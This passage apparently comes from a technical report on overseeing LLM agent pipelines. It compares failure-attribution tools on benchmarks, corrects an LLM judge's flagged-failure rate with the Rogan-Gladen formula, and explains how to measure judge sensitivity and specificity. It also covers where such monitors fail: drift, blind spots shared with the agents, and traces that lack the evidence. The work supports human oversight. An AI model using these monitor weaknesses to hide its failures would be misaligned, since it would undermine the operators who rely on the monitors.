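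Later tools did better. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on more than 2,000 failures. They made some by planting a fault in a successful run, and labelled others by correcting one step at a time until the run succeeded. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces which steps depend on which, to separate the source of an error from the steps that inherited it. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains on labelled failures, then ranks the steps by their words and word fragments, using no language model to pick the step.

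| Tool | Test runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgenTracer | Who&When, 126 runs by automatically designed teams | 63.7% | 37.3% |
| AgenTracer | Who&When, 58 runs by a hand-built team | 63.8% | 20.7% |
| FALAT | Who&When, the same 126 runs | 68.0% | 46.0% |
| FALAT | Who&When, the same 58 runs | 73.0% | 29.1% |
| RecordRoute | Who&When Pro, 6,257 runs with planted errors | 85.1% | 88.5% |
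| RecordRoute | TraceElephant, 218 natural failures | Not measured | 27.1% |

(For FALAT, each figure is the best among three underlying models.)

The 88.5% score is weak evidence of how well a model would do on natural failures. *ReCast* (2026) explains that Who&When Pro was built by planting one error in a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. Planting an error can leave artifacts that give away the faulty step. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined two of the benchmark's agent systems and found that a simple word-based classifier, given each step's reasoning in isolation, picked the faulty step in 95–100% of runs. In one system, the agent's recorded reasoning almost always stopped at the planted error. GPT-4.1 found the right step in only 59% of that system's runs.

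On another benchmark, AFTraj, a similar classifier beat GPT-4.1 on planted errors (66% to 48%) but did worse on natural ones (20% to 55%). An operator who chose a tool by its score on planted errors could easily pick the wrong one. RecordRoute's accuracy also fell to 55% on agent frameworks that were missing from its training data, and a company's own pipeline will usually be missing from that data too.

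F1 scores for naming the agents at fault also need careful interpretation. With VerifyMAS, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49% on Who&When for naming the agent, but no model scored above 7.4% for naming both the agent and the type of error. On Aegis, Xu and Gao found that blaming every agent scored 49.2%, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. However, it gave exactly the right set of agents in only 1.5% of runs, compared with 20.7% for GPT-4.1.

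Some failures can't be traced to a single step. Rahman and colleagues report that about 43% of failed runs went wrong gradually, with no turning point. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failures of customer-service agents and could confirm a decisive step in only 11%. In most of the others the agent had given up, and by convention the label marked the end of the run. A rule that always names the last step, without reading the trace, was therefore right 67–96% of the time. Any tool that claims to locate failures should have to beat that rule.

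A short list of likely steps is a more realistic goal than the exact step. The three steps RecordRoute ranked most likely included the fault in 78% of 126 natural failures from *CatchBench*. Those runs averaged about nine steps, so three steps picked at random would have included the fault in about 35% of them. In the longer runs from Who&When's hand-built agent team, FALAT picked a step within five steps of the error in up to 53% of cases.

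All these accuracy figures also apply only to runs already known to have failed. If a judge catches 70% of failures and a tool then locates the faulty step in 29% of those, the operator gets the right step for only about 20% of all failures.

### From the observed rate to the true rate

A dashboard usually plots the share of runs that the judge flags. That share mixes real failures with false alarms:

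observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for judges, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the corrected figure with a confidence interval.

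Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%, and the true failure rate doubles:

| True failure rate | Failures flagged | Sound runs flagged | Dashboard shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5% | 4.75% | 8.25% |
| 10% | 7% | 4.5% | 11.5% |

Failures have doubled, but the failure rate on the dashboard has risen by only two-fifths. The correction recovers the true rate of 10%: (0.115 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.065 / 0.65 = 0.10.

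It can't recover the information lost to the judge's errors. Detecting the move from 8.25% to 11.5% takes about 1,320 scored runs before the change and 1,320 after, by the earlier sample-size formula. A perfect judge would need about 430 in each period. At 100 tasks a day, collecting 1,320 scored runs takes 13 days if the judge scores every task, but more than four months if it scores one in ten.

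The signal nearly disappears with a weaker judge. At GPT-5.5's rates on the software-engineering runs, the same doubling would raise the dashboard figure from 56.1% to 57.5%.

### Measuring the judge

To estimate the two rates, people label a set of runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the judge flags 70 of 100 failed runs and passes 190 of 200 sound ones, its estimated sensitivity is 70% and its specificity 95%.

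At a true failure rate of 5%, a random sample of 210 tasks would contain about 200 sound tasks but only about ten failures. The operator has to add failures from other sources, such as reopened tasks, complaints and seeded faults. If the added failures are easier to spot than typical ones, the measured sensitivity will be too high.

When failures are rare, errors in sensitivity matter less than errors in specificity. If the dashboard shows a failure rate of 11.5%, a true sensitivity of 60% or 80% instead of 70% would change the corrected rate from 10% to 11.8% or 8.7%. A specificity of 93% or 97% instead of 95% would change it to 7.1% or 12.7%. With 200 sound runs, the margin of error on specificity is about three points, so the corrected rate is rough. Most extra labelling should go into random live tasks, because most of them are sound and so improve the specificity estimate.

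*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the method at a larger scale, using 164 labelled pairs of review comments to correct GPT-5.4's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. Among the labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The correction assumes that both accuracy rates hold across all 65,704 pairs.

A correction formula cannot recover the true defect rate when a judge flags nothing, because an observed rate of zero gives a corrected rate that is zero or negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge in live use that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. In one batch it reported no defects, although people had confirmed 23.

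### When the judge or the agents change

A judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate can change when either the judge or the agents change. Suppose a new planner prompt doubles the true failure rate from 5% to 10%. The new failures are mostly omitted requirements, which the judge often misses, so its sensitivity falls from 70% to 40% while its false-positive rate stays at 5%. The failure rate on the dashboard rises only from 8.25% to 8.5%. Correcting the new figure with the old sensitivity and false-positive rate gives 5.4%, about half the true rate.

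*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using the same two rates for different models can reverse a comparison, making the worse model look better. Naagarajan and Streif found that text-based monitoring can be fragile. When they changed the model that played the customer in their simulated conversations, the score of the same monitor, which compared each transcript with successful ones, fell from 0.805 to 0.547 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

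A change in the judge can look like a change in the pipeline. If the judge's specificity falls from 95% to 90% while the true failure rate stays at 5%, the failure rate on the dashboard rises from 8.25% to 13%, and applying the old correction gives 12.3%. The operator may not know that anything has changed, since a provider fault like Anthropic's in 2025 can affect the judge without warning, just as it can affect the agents.

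To detect changes in the judge, the operator can have it score the same set of labelled traces every week. If it used to flag 10 of the 200 sound traces and now flags 20, the judge has changed. Scoring the set twice on the same day shows how much the verdicts vary by chance. The operator should also request a fixed model version where the provider offers one, store the version with every score, and run the old and new judges side by side before switching.

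A fixed set of labeled runs can't show whether the judge still works on mistakes made by new agents, so people need to label fresh runs after each major change to the agents.

### Shared blind spots and missing evidence

Critics object that a judge from the same model family as the agents will tend to accept the agents' mistakes, and the evidence on reviewers supports them. But the correction doesn't require the judge's errors to be independent of the agents'. If the judge misses the same omissions as the coding agents, its measured sensitivity will be low, as long as people find the labelled failures without the judge's help. An operator who labels only the runs the judge flagged won't find the failures it missed.

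Training a judge on human labels may help more than choosing a larger one. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a 4-billion-parameter model, on labelled runs and had it choose among several attempts at each terminal task. The success rate was 81.8% for a single attempt, 84.3% when the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro chose, and 90.2% when Scout chose. Scout led the best general-purpose judge by only 0.6 points on software tasks, which made up less of Scout's training.

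A judge is also limited to what the trace contains. In Naagarajan and Streif's customer-service tasks, success depended on the final state of a database, and a failed conversation could end as politely as a successful one. Their judge, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, called 99% of runs failures. Its confidence in those verdicts ranked failed runs above successful ones no better than chance.

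More complete traces partly solve this problem. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which introduced TraceElephant, found that the full execution record significantly improved attribution and that replaying runs improved it further. The operator can also add evidence that the agents didn't produce, such as the database's contents after the task or, for the refund task, the bank statement. But if ordinary software can check the result against that evidence, a fixed check is cheaper and more reliable than a judge.

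Naagarajan and Streif conclude that monitors like these should rank runs for human review, not replace it. With a sensitivity of 70%, a specificity of 95% and a true failure rate of 5%, about 42% of flagged runs are real failures. A person reading flagged runs therefore finds failures about eight times as often as one reading runs at random. The judge passes the other 30% of failures, so reviewers also have to read a random sample of the runs it passed.
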